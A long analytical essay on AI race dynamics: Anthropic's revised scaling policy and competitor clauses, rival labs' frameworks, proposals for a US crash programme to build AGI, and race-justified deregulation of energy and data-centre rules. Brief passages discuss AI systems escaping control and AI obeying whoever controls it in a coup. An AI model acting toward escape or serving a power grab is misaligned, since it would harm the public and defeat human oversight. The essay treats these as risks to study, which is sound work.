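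The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made only one exception concerning rivals, for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, version 2 made the exception much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and to press the US government for regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

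Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 and helped METR develop the idea in 2023, says such exceptions were always part of it. METR suggested that if careless companies rushed ahead, a careful one might keep going after it had tried everything else and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, though other supporters did hope for one. An early post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, argued that Anthropic's policy made a pause more likely if the company couldn't put protections in place quickly enough.

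Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, but protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers, which many had expected ASL-4 to require, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

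### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that, with AI advancing so rapidly, the company didn't think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic makes the argument more fully in its policy. It writes that if one company pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

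This is the counterfactual argument for building AGI, applied to keeping a safeguard, and it likewise sets no upper limit on risk.

Short timelines made the old promise much harder to keep. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next major thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready for state-backed attackers by then unless the company paused, perhaps for several years, or accepted restrictions that would slow it just as much. The research organisation RAND had described the highest of its own security standards as "currently not possible". With ten years to prepare, Anthropic might have been able to keep its promise without pausing.

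Karnofsky's other main reason has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt enormous pressure to find that the model hadn't crossed it. He worried about this incentive, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

The evidence was also vague enough for such pressure to matter. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish. Karnofsky thinks a pause based on evidence like this would look like a false alarm and help rivals raise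 money and recruit.

### What Appendix A commits Anthropic to

The remaining promises about rivals are in "Appendix A: Commitments Related to Competitors". The latest text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July and still listed as the current version by Anthropic (2026) on a page updated on 2 December. It describes three situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can. The duty to delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
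- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make such an argument. It must then match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard significantly reduces risk compared with its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It must make a significant effort to do as well, but it need not delay anything.

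The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead resembles the leader's behavior in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader uses its lead for safety work.

Both promises to delay depend on the term "highly capable", which sets a high bar. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The bar is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research plausibly caused much of the increase. Anthropic clarified in version 3.4 that progress must actually speed up, so merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes does not count. Amodei's September essay suggests that the bar may be met soon.

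If Anthropic reaches it only weeks ahead of a careless rival, Appendix A does not require a delay, because Anthropic has no clear lead and cannot say that all its competitors are careful. The promises to wait therefore don't cover a close race, when Anthropic would be under the most pressure not to wait.

Anthropic can still choose to wait. In April, version 3.1 added that the company might pause in other circumstances. In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to work on protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay is evidence that the company will sometimes wait, but an option to wait binds it much less than a promise would.

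### Who decides, and on what evidence?

Anthropic itself decides whether one of these situations applies. It warns in the appendix that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgement. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know what safeguards rivals have, and sometimes even what their models can do, especially models still in training or used only internally. The promises to delay apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence, so it is free to continue when it doesn't know. Karnofsky describes this part of the policy as signalling intentions, and thinks a robust solution to the coordination problem would need a different mechanism.

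Anthropic has some internal checks. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. When the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies continuing by comparing itself with rivals, it must also explain what it knows about them and what it has done to encourage regulation.

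These rules make it harder to cite a rival's conduct casually, but Anthropic's leaders and governing bodies still make the decision. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version leaves out important information. The board can change the whole policy after consulting the trust.

Anthropic replaced its old competitor clause without ever invoking it, partly because of what it expected rivals to do. Karnofsky considered keeping the clause until the company needed it, but feared rivals would conclude they could scrap their own promises as soon as these became inconvenient. Anthropic's July text says the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

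### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, with advice from an internal safety group.

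The duty to announce the change is valuable because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the clause. The duty to stay safer than the rival is less demanding than it sounds, since the clause applies only when the rival's protection is inadequate.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was closer to Anthropic's current one. Google DeepMind recommended certain safeguards for the whole industry and said that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month depended on rivals less obviously. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same thing, Meta's might no longer be unique, so Meta could lose its reason to stop even without a clause about competitors.

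### What happens if everyone waits for everyone else?

Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. It now starts with a lower level and promises to raise them only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Suppose two companies rate their precautions from 0 to 10. Each would accept level 8 if the other did too, but neither would go above level 3 alone. If both start at 8 and come down only when the other does, they stay at 8. If they have the same preferences but start at 3, and each goes up only after seeing the other at 8, they stay at 3 because neither goes first.

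A third company that stays at level 3 whatever happens would bring the others down to 3 under either rule, though companies following OpenAI's clause would have to stay slightly above it. The least careful company thus determines roughly how careful everyone is, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid. The unconditional part of Anthropic's policy matters because promises that don't depend on rivals at least set a minimum.

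Waiting for every competitor also becomes harder as the number of competitors grows. Suppose a company has four rivals and, for each one, an 80% chance of getting strong evidence that the rival is careful. If the chances are independent, the company has only a 41% chance of getting that evidence about all four. Even at 90% each, the chance is only 66%, so the companies might all be careful and still be unable to prove it to one another.

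How far a rival's conduct excuses a company also depends on the type of danger. Someone who wants help making a weapon will look for the least protected model, so one company's safeguard achieves little if an equally capable model is available without it. Loss of control is different, because each company's system might escape control separately. If five companies each run an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 23%. If one stops, the total falls to about 19%. Each of the five can therefore truthfully say that most of the danger would remain if it stopped.

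Karnofsky believes that some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, so he does not think the current situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If those companies would rather race than have everyone hold back, a conditional offer won't persuade them. But he wrote that in February, before leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slower pace. If more companies now want restraint, there is more to gain from a promise that specifies exactly what the others must do and how they can prove it.

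### Was the old promise ever a constraint?

Many critics felt that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the pledge and that abandoning it makes future cooperation harder, between companies and with governments. He compares the pledge with an earlier impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. He says Anthropic did nothing to correct that impression.

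Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the sceptic evidently hadn't read them. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people that impression.

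The critics argue that a promise never constrained a company if the company could drop it once it became too hard to keep. This is largely true of the pledge to pause, which Anthropic withdrew before it had to choose between breaking it and falling behind. The policy did influence decisions that required less sacrifice. Karnofsky believes that without this policy or something very like it, Anthropic would not have protected its models as well against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and a public goal helped get them to cooperate.

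Anthropic hopes that its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public but non-binding goals, will have the same effect. One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders paid to do so combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting the goal didn't require a pause.

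Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They dislike the loss of the pledge because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open in return. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation, given its own argument. But they value the Risk Reports, which cover some models the public cannot use, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

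They think a company that cannot meet its own standard has three choices. It can pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use its escape clause, or drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company with an escape clause is tempted to argue that its own added risk is small even when it isn't. Several critics partly agree. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise, and Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable", though both think the company should still be held accountable for making the promise.

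An honest conditional promise is better than one a company will break. But Anthropic chooses whether to break the old promise, so it is not merely predicting that it would. Honesty also doesn't make the new conditions good. Anthropic could have promised to delay for a fixed period even in a close race, or to accept an outside body's judgement about whether its rivals were careful.

### Do laws limit these clauses?

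California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies write their own frameworks, and the law sets no minimum level of safety. They can change a framework if they publish the new version with their reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore include a clause that makes its commitments depend on competitors' conduct, and would probably break the law only if it misled people about the clause or ignored the conditions it had set. Anthropic complies through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily change its legal duties.

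The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with parts of the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This makes it harder to justify a large risk by pointing to a rival's conduct, but the companies still propose their own criteria for what is acceptable.

A law that required the same safeguard of every developer would remove most of the need for competitor clauses, because no company under that law could gain by skipping the safeguard. But the law would not bind developers in countries that refused to adopt it.

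## Should a democratic state run a crash programme to build AGI?

A government could end the competition between its own AI companies by merging them into a single national project. Some people want a democratic state, usually the United States, to do this as part of a crash programme, a heavily funded, state-led effort to reach AGI as fast as possible. The American government has so far used the language of such a programme but has not started one.

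### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI much smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that the US government would have to take charge of AGI. He also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he has a financial interest in his forecasts.

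He begins with the timeline. Each year, developers were using about three times as much computing power, and better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as effective, so effective computing power grew roughly tenfold. Four years of this growth had taken models from GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compares to a clever high-school student. He thought another jump that size could produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job, and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Companies could then run huge numbers of automated researchers, which might make a decade of progress in a year and so reach superintelligence.

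Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted a hundred hours. He thinks the leading country might even be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding a rival's submarines. This argument depends on a fast takeoff as well as a short timeline, because a lead of a year or two is worth much less if technology keeps advancing at its old pace. He also wants the lead for safety, because a country with a rival close behind has no time to stop and fix a misaligned system.

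A lead gives little advantage if the rival can steal the work. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that American companies would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He argues that no company can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service without the government's help with things like vetting staff and securing buildings.

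He concludes that the state must take over. In a summary republished by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he wrote that "No startup can handle superintelligence" and expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars and allied democracies join in. He finds it absurd to leave such a powerful weapon to company executives when the government has a chain of command and constitutional limits.

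Aschenbrenner's security argument alone doesn't support a government crash programme to build AGI, because a government can guard a company's secrets without directing its research. He also needs to show that public officials would make better decisions than executives about how fast to develop AGI and how to use it.

### How his forecasts have held up

The blogger Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the essays with events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or stayed on track, but most of the political proposals had not been carried out. The companies had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. The US government had also loosened its export controls.

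It is too early to tell whether Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 is right. If OpenAI meets its target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, his forecast would be off by only a few months.

The forecast about leaks is harder to check. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how to secure a state project, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier company in the United States. But a spy inside a company may not have obtained its most important methods, and Chinese researchers may have found some of them independently.

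Companies have developed the technology roughly on Aschenbrenner's schedule without a government project, so the United States evidently didn't need one to move this quickly. His doubts about whether companies can handle what they build look stronger. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

### The Commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

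In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI as the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress, MeriTalk reported. Under its plan, Congress would let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project top priority for supplies. Unlike Aschenbrenner, the Commission did not propose merging AI companies.

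The Commission proposed no budget and was vague about the goal. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but added that such AI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. Congress could not easily use that definition to tell when the programme had succeeded.

The Commission also offered little evidence that the United States needed the programme. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the Commission judged the United States and China "neck and neck" across several emerging technologies, and which one led depended on the technology. That comparison doesn't show that China was close to AGI or trying to build it first.

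One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That may be true, but it would justify a crash programme for almost any important technology. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is weak too. The state had to pay for the bombs because no company was building them in 1942, whereas several companies are already spending enormous sums on AGI. The wartime scientists also knew what they had to make and could find out in a single test whether it worked.

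### What the government did

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics that members of his administration compared the mission's scale to that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. But the Energy Department, which runs the mission, says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American scientists and engineers within ten years.

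The Energy Department is supposed to connect federal supercomputers and scientific data on one platform, where researchers can train and use AI models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* lists six priority fields, which include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors but not AGI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, provides general leadership, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying out the order.

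Trump's order set out a plan and left the Energy Department to assemble the resources, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. The department said it could draw on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, most of whom already worked at its laboratories. In December 2025 it announced early investments of more than $320 million. OpenAI raised nearly 400 times as much in one funding round the following March.

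The Genesis Mission resembles a crash programme because it is led by the state and has tight deadlines. One deadline gave the department nine months to show the platform working on a scientific problem. But the mission is meant to speed up science with AI, and its early funding was tiny compared with that of companies trying to build AGI.

In June 2026 Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster by adapting the best commercial and open-source technology, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that the agencies must also guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. The directive addresses Aschenbrenner's worry about theft while leaving the companies to build the models.

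The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, sounds more like a crash programme. It is a committee that coordinates federal work on AI to keep the United States ahead. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and all four have other jobs. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff, but mentioned no budget or separate staff.

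The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers to assess risks from AI, including whether developers can control their models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

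On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the six companies that had signed its September accord. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. These promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

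Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that "we need to win". He also said Trump wanted nothing to bottleneck innovation and that fixed legislation might soon be obsolete. The task force thus shares the aim of a crash programme, but it relies on private companies to achieve it and has spent its first two months mostly on oversight.

### Would a rival let the project finish?

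A government that launches a crash programme reveals its intentions to its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that those rivals will respond. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would let the United States dominate them, they would have a strong reason to stop it. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and might eventually attack power plants or data centres. The United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

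A crash programme to build AGI would be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project, which had its main laboratory in the mountains of New Mexico. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is visible to satellites and cannot move, so a rival could find it and try to stop the programme. This objection is especially awkward for people who support a crash programme on the grounds that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, since the greater the advantage, the more a rival will risk to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman make much the same point in *The Manhattan Trap*.

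Supporters of a state project can reply that private data centres are just as visible. A rival that fears superintelligence has reason to attack whichever company or government is closest to building it. This is a good reply, but state control still matters. A company can plausibly say that it is building a product, while a government that has announced a race for AGI has removed most of the doubt about its purpose. A state project might also concentrate the most important work in one place, although the government could avoid this by using many sites.

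It is also unclear how well the threat of sabotage would work. From outside, a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like one that produces a better chatbot, and a breakthrough in algorithms needs no new building that a rival could spot. A rival might therefore attack too early or too late. It might also decide not to attack, because bombing American data centres could start a war.

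### Who would check a single project?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, examine the case for merging Western AGI projects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They are uncertain how a merger would affect security and the race with China, but they think it would clearly concentrate power. They tentatively conclude that merging would be a mistake.

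When several companies have similar models, customers and researchers who dislike one company's conduct can go to another. Competition also gives the companies a reason to sell access to their best models, which spreads the technology's benefits and lets outsiders see what it can do. A single government project would have no domestic competitor and less reason to share its models. The government would also be building AI that it is supposed to regulate.

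In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden describe a more extreme danger. Anyone who wants to seize power normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems that could do these people's jobs might obey whoever controlled them. If a single project had much better AI than everyone else, only a few people would need to agree to a coup.

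Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence in private hands would also concentrate power, and with fewer constitutional limits. OpenAI's founders feared the same thing when they refused to give Musk control. This reply is stronger if one company pulls far ahead, because the choice would then be between an unelected executive and a government that courts and voters can restrain. It is weaker if several companies stay roughly level, as they were in late 2026, because merging them would destroy an existing balance of power.

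Secrecy also weakens constitutional limits. Most members of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what they were paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. An AGI project secret enough to keep out Chinese spies could be hard for American legislators and judges to oversee.

### Would one project be safer?

Supporters of a merger argue that the government could protect one project better than several companies. Hadshar and Davidson answer that it could give the same help to several companies, and that a single project might provoke bigger attacks sooner. The Manhattan Project was a single government project, yet Soviet spies worked inside it and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of an American one. If *America's Superintelligence Project* is right that China has penetrated every frontier company, merging them would bring all the spies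 into the same organisation. Vetting everyone again might remove them, but it would take time and the project would lose some good researchers.

A stronger advantage of unified control is that the leading company would no longer have to worry about the next American company. The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much this could matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of China, and that a full set of precautions takes ten months. In the model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by those ten months, then divided by enmity. If enmity between the American companies is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

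After a merger, only the lead over China matters. Even if enmity with China is at its maximum of 1, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. But China may respond to the merger by speeding up. If that cut the lead to two months, the risk would return to 80%, and if it cut the lead further, the merger would have increased the risk.

The calculation also assumes that the project spends its whole lead on safety work. A project that Congress created for "racing to and acquiring" AGI might not do that, and its managers would have to explain to their funders why they were waiting. A government that wanted the safety benefit would need to give the project permission at the outset to slow down later.

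### Could several countries share it?

Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States pool resources with a small group of other democracies, as it did with Britain for the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Under his plan, a wider group of countries would get peaceful benefits from the technology. Adding members to the smaller group would bring more money and talent, but also more people who could leak secrets.

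Other proposals start from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, where governments jointly pay for machines that few could afford alone. CERN publishes its results, which suits research with little military value but would be reckless for AGI if the dangers are as great as advocates of a crash programme believe. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis therefore suggest a more secretive body in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other development. This would end the race if every country capable of building AGI joined and obeyed the ban, but the proposal leaves aside whether that is politically possible.

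William MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a more commercial model. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they argue that Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a better model for AGI than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 and divided the votes roughly in proportion to investment. The United States began with about 61% of the votes but still needed some support from other members for important decisions.

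An AGI project on these lines could leave the United States with the largest share while giving its allies income, access and some power to block decisions. This would partly address the worry about concentrated power, since American officials could not legally use the system however they liked. But the allies' votes on a board may not matter much if all the computers are in the United States and its government seizes them. The allies would be in a stronger position if they hosted some of the data centres.

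Countries that expected AGI within a few years could also follow Intelsat's example by agreeing on the essentials first. Intelsat's founders began with an interim agreement and launched their first satellite the next year, but the permanent terms did not come into force until 1973. The countries in an AGI agreement would still have to decide what to do about China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a rival network, Intersputnik, which did the United States little harm, but a rival AGI project could be far more dangerous.

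## How has the AI race been used to speed up data centres and loosen rules?

A government can act on the race argument without running its own AGI project. The Trump administration has mostly tried to remove rules that slow private companies. Many American laws contain a faster procedure for emergencies or an exception for national security, so an official who declares that the country is in danger of losing a race can use powers that Congress wrote for events such as floods and wars. The declaration doesn't have to include a forecast of AGI, and the main presidential orders don't contain one. They describe a contest with adversaries and present delay as a danger in itself.

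### The energy emergency

Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In his order, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), he wrote that the energy shortage would soon get much worse because of the demand for power from "the next generation of technology". The order never mentions AI, but E&E News' *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense* reported it as a response to the needs of the technology industry and the military.

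Trump gave agencies 30 days to list energy projects that might qualify for emergency treatment. The Army Corps of Engineers can then speed up permits for work in rivers and wetlands. Officials normally consult wildlife experts before they approve a project that could harm an endangered species, but in an emergency they can act first and finish the consultation once the emergency is under control. This exception makes sense for a flood, which is over in days or weeks, but Trump's energy emergency has lasted almost two years. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (Federal Register, 2026) extended it in January 2026.

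In April 2025 the Interior Department used the emergency to cut its shorter environmental reviews from up to a year to 14 days, and its full reviews from about two years to 28 days. One of the first projects to benefit was a uranium mine in Utah. Fifteen states sued the following month, arguing that there was no emergency because the country was producing more energy than ever.

The order's definition of energy covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat and hydropower, but not wind or solar. On the same day, Trump froze new federal approvals for wind farms, a freeze that a federal judge struck down in December 2025. A government that feared losing the AI race for lack of electricity would presumably want every source available, especially solar farms, which are among the quickest power plants to build. The administration answers that data centres need power around the clock,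 which is a fair reason to want gas plants as well, but not to block other sources.

### Faster permits for data centres

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The plan had no legal force but recommended dozens of steps, including faster permits, keeping old power plants open and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. Trump signed an order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), the same day. It put the plan's infrastructure section into practice, according to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

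It covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the turbines, power lines and chips they depend on. A project also qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it "protects national security", or if any one of four cabinet secretaries designates it, so officials have wide discretion to include projects.

The National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study the effects of a major action before they take it. Trump told agencies to look for existing categorical exclusions that could cover data centres and to create new ones. These exclusions are for types of action that normally do little harm and so don't need a detailed study. Agencies must also presume that financial support covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger the act. A $4.9 billion government loan towards a $10 billion data centre would therefore probably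 not lead to an environmental review.

Trump also told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change air, water and toxic-waste rules that affect these projects, and told other departments to offer federal land. But most American data centres stand on private land, where state and local authorities issue most of the permits. Federal review was often not what delayed those projects.

### Keeping old power plants open

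The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency, usually for up to 90 days at a time. Earlier secretaries mostly used this authority during storms and heatwaves. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to keep running, and he renewed the order when it ran out. By the end of the year he had issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana and Colorado.

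Wright based the first Campbell order on a forecast of tight supplies that summer, not on AI. But Trump had told the department in April to use this power more, citing demand from AI data centres. In July the department warned that the risk of blackouts could be 100 times higher by 2030 if plants kept closing on schedule. Critics objected that its calculation left out most of the plants developers were likely to build by then.

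Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, had already bought a gas plant to help replace it. The company reported that running Campbell had cost a net $80 million by the end of September 2025, or about $600,000 a day. Federal regulators let the company recover the money from electricity customers across much of the Midwest, whether or not they lived near a data centre.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

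In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump tried to do something similar without Congress by signing *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote in it that the United States was in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its AI companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

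A president can't cancel a state law. Federal law can override one (known as pre-emption), but this normally takes an act of Congress or a regulation Congress has authorised. Trump's order therefore works indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous laws and deny some broadband money to the states that had passed them. It also told two other agencies to look for ways federal rules might override state ones.

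A year later, this had produced mostly threats and little law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the administration had relied on an order, a framework for legislation and a draft policy statement, none of which is a statute. The Federal Trade Commission published the draft statement in July, more than three months after Trump's deadline. In it, the commission argues that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced that law, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

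Colorado partly gave in, although no court ordered it to. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the state's original law, which was meant to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026 the governor signed a weaker version that mainly requires companies to notify people. The privacy group EPIC complained that the state had removed many safety and testing requirements.

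The Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI that creates fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The ban seems unlikely to help China compete in AI. In September, a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

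The FRONTIER Act, a House bill sponsored by a Republican and a Democrat, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stricter laws than the federal one. Her version has a better chance from January, when Democrats take control of the House.

### What companies asked for

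AI companies had asked for much of this. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals for the Action Plan, asking for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also wanted the government to protect its freedom to train on copyrighted work. OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not.

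Later events have weakened the claim that copyright would decide the AI race. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and remained a leading AI developer. Trump's December order also lists respect for copyright among the aims of a national framework.

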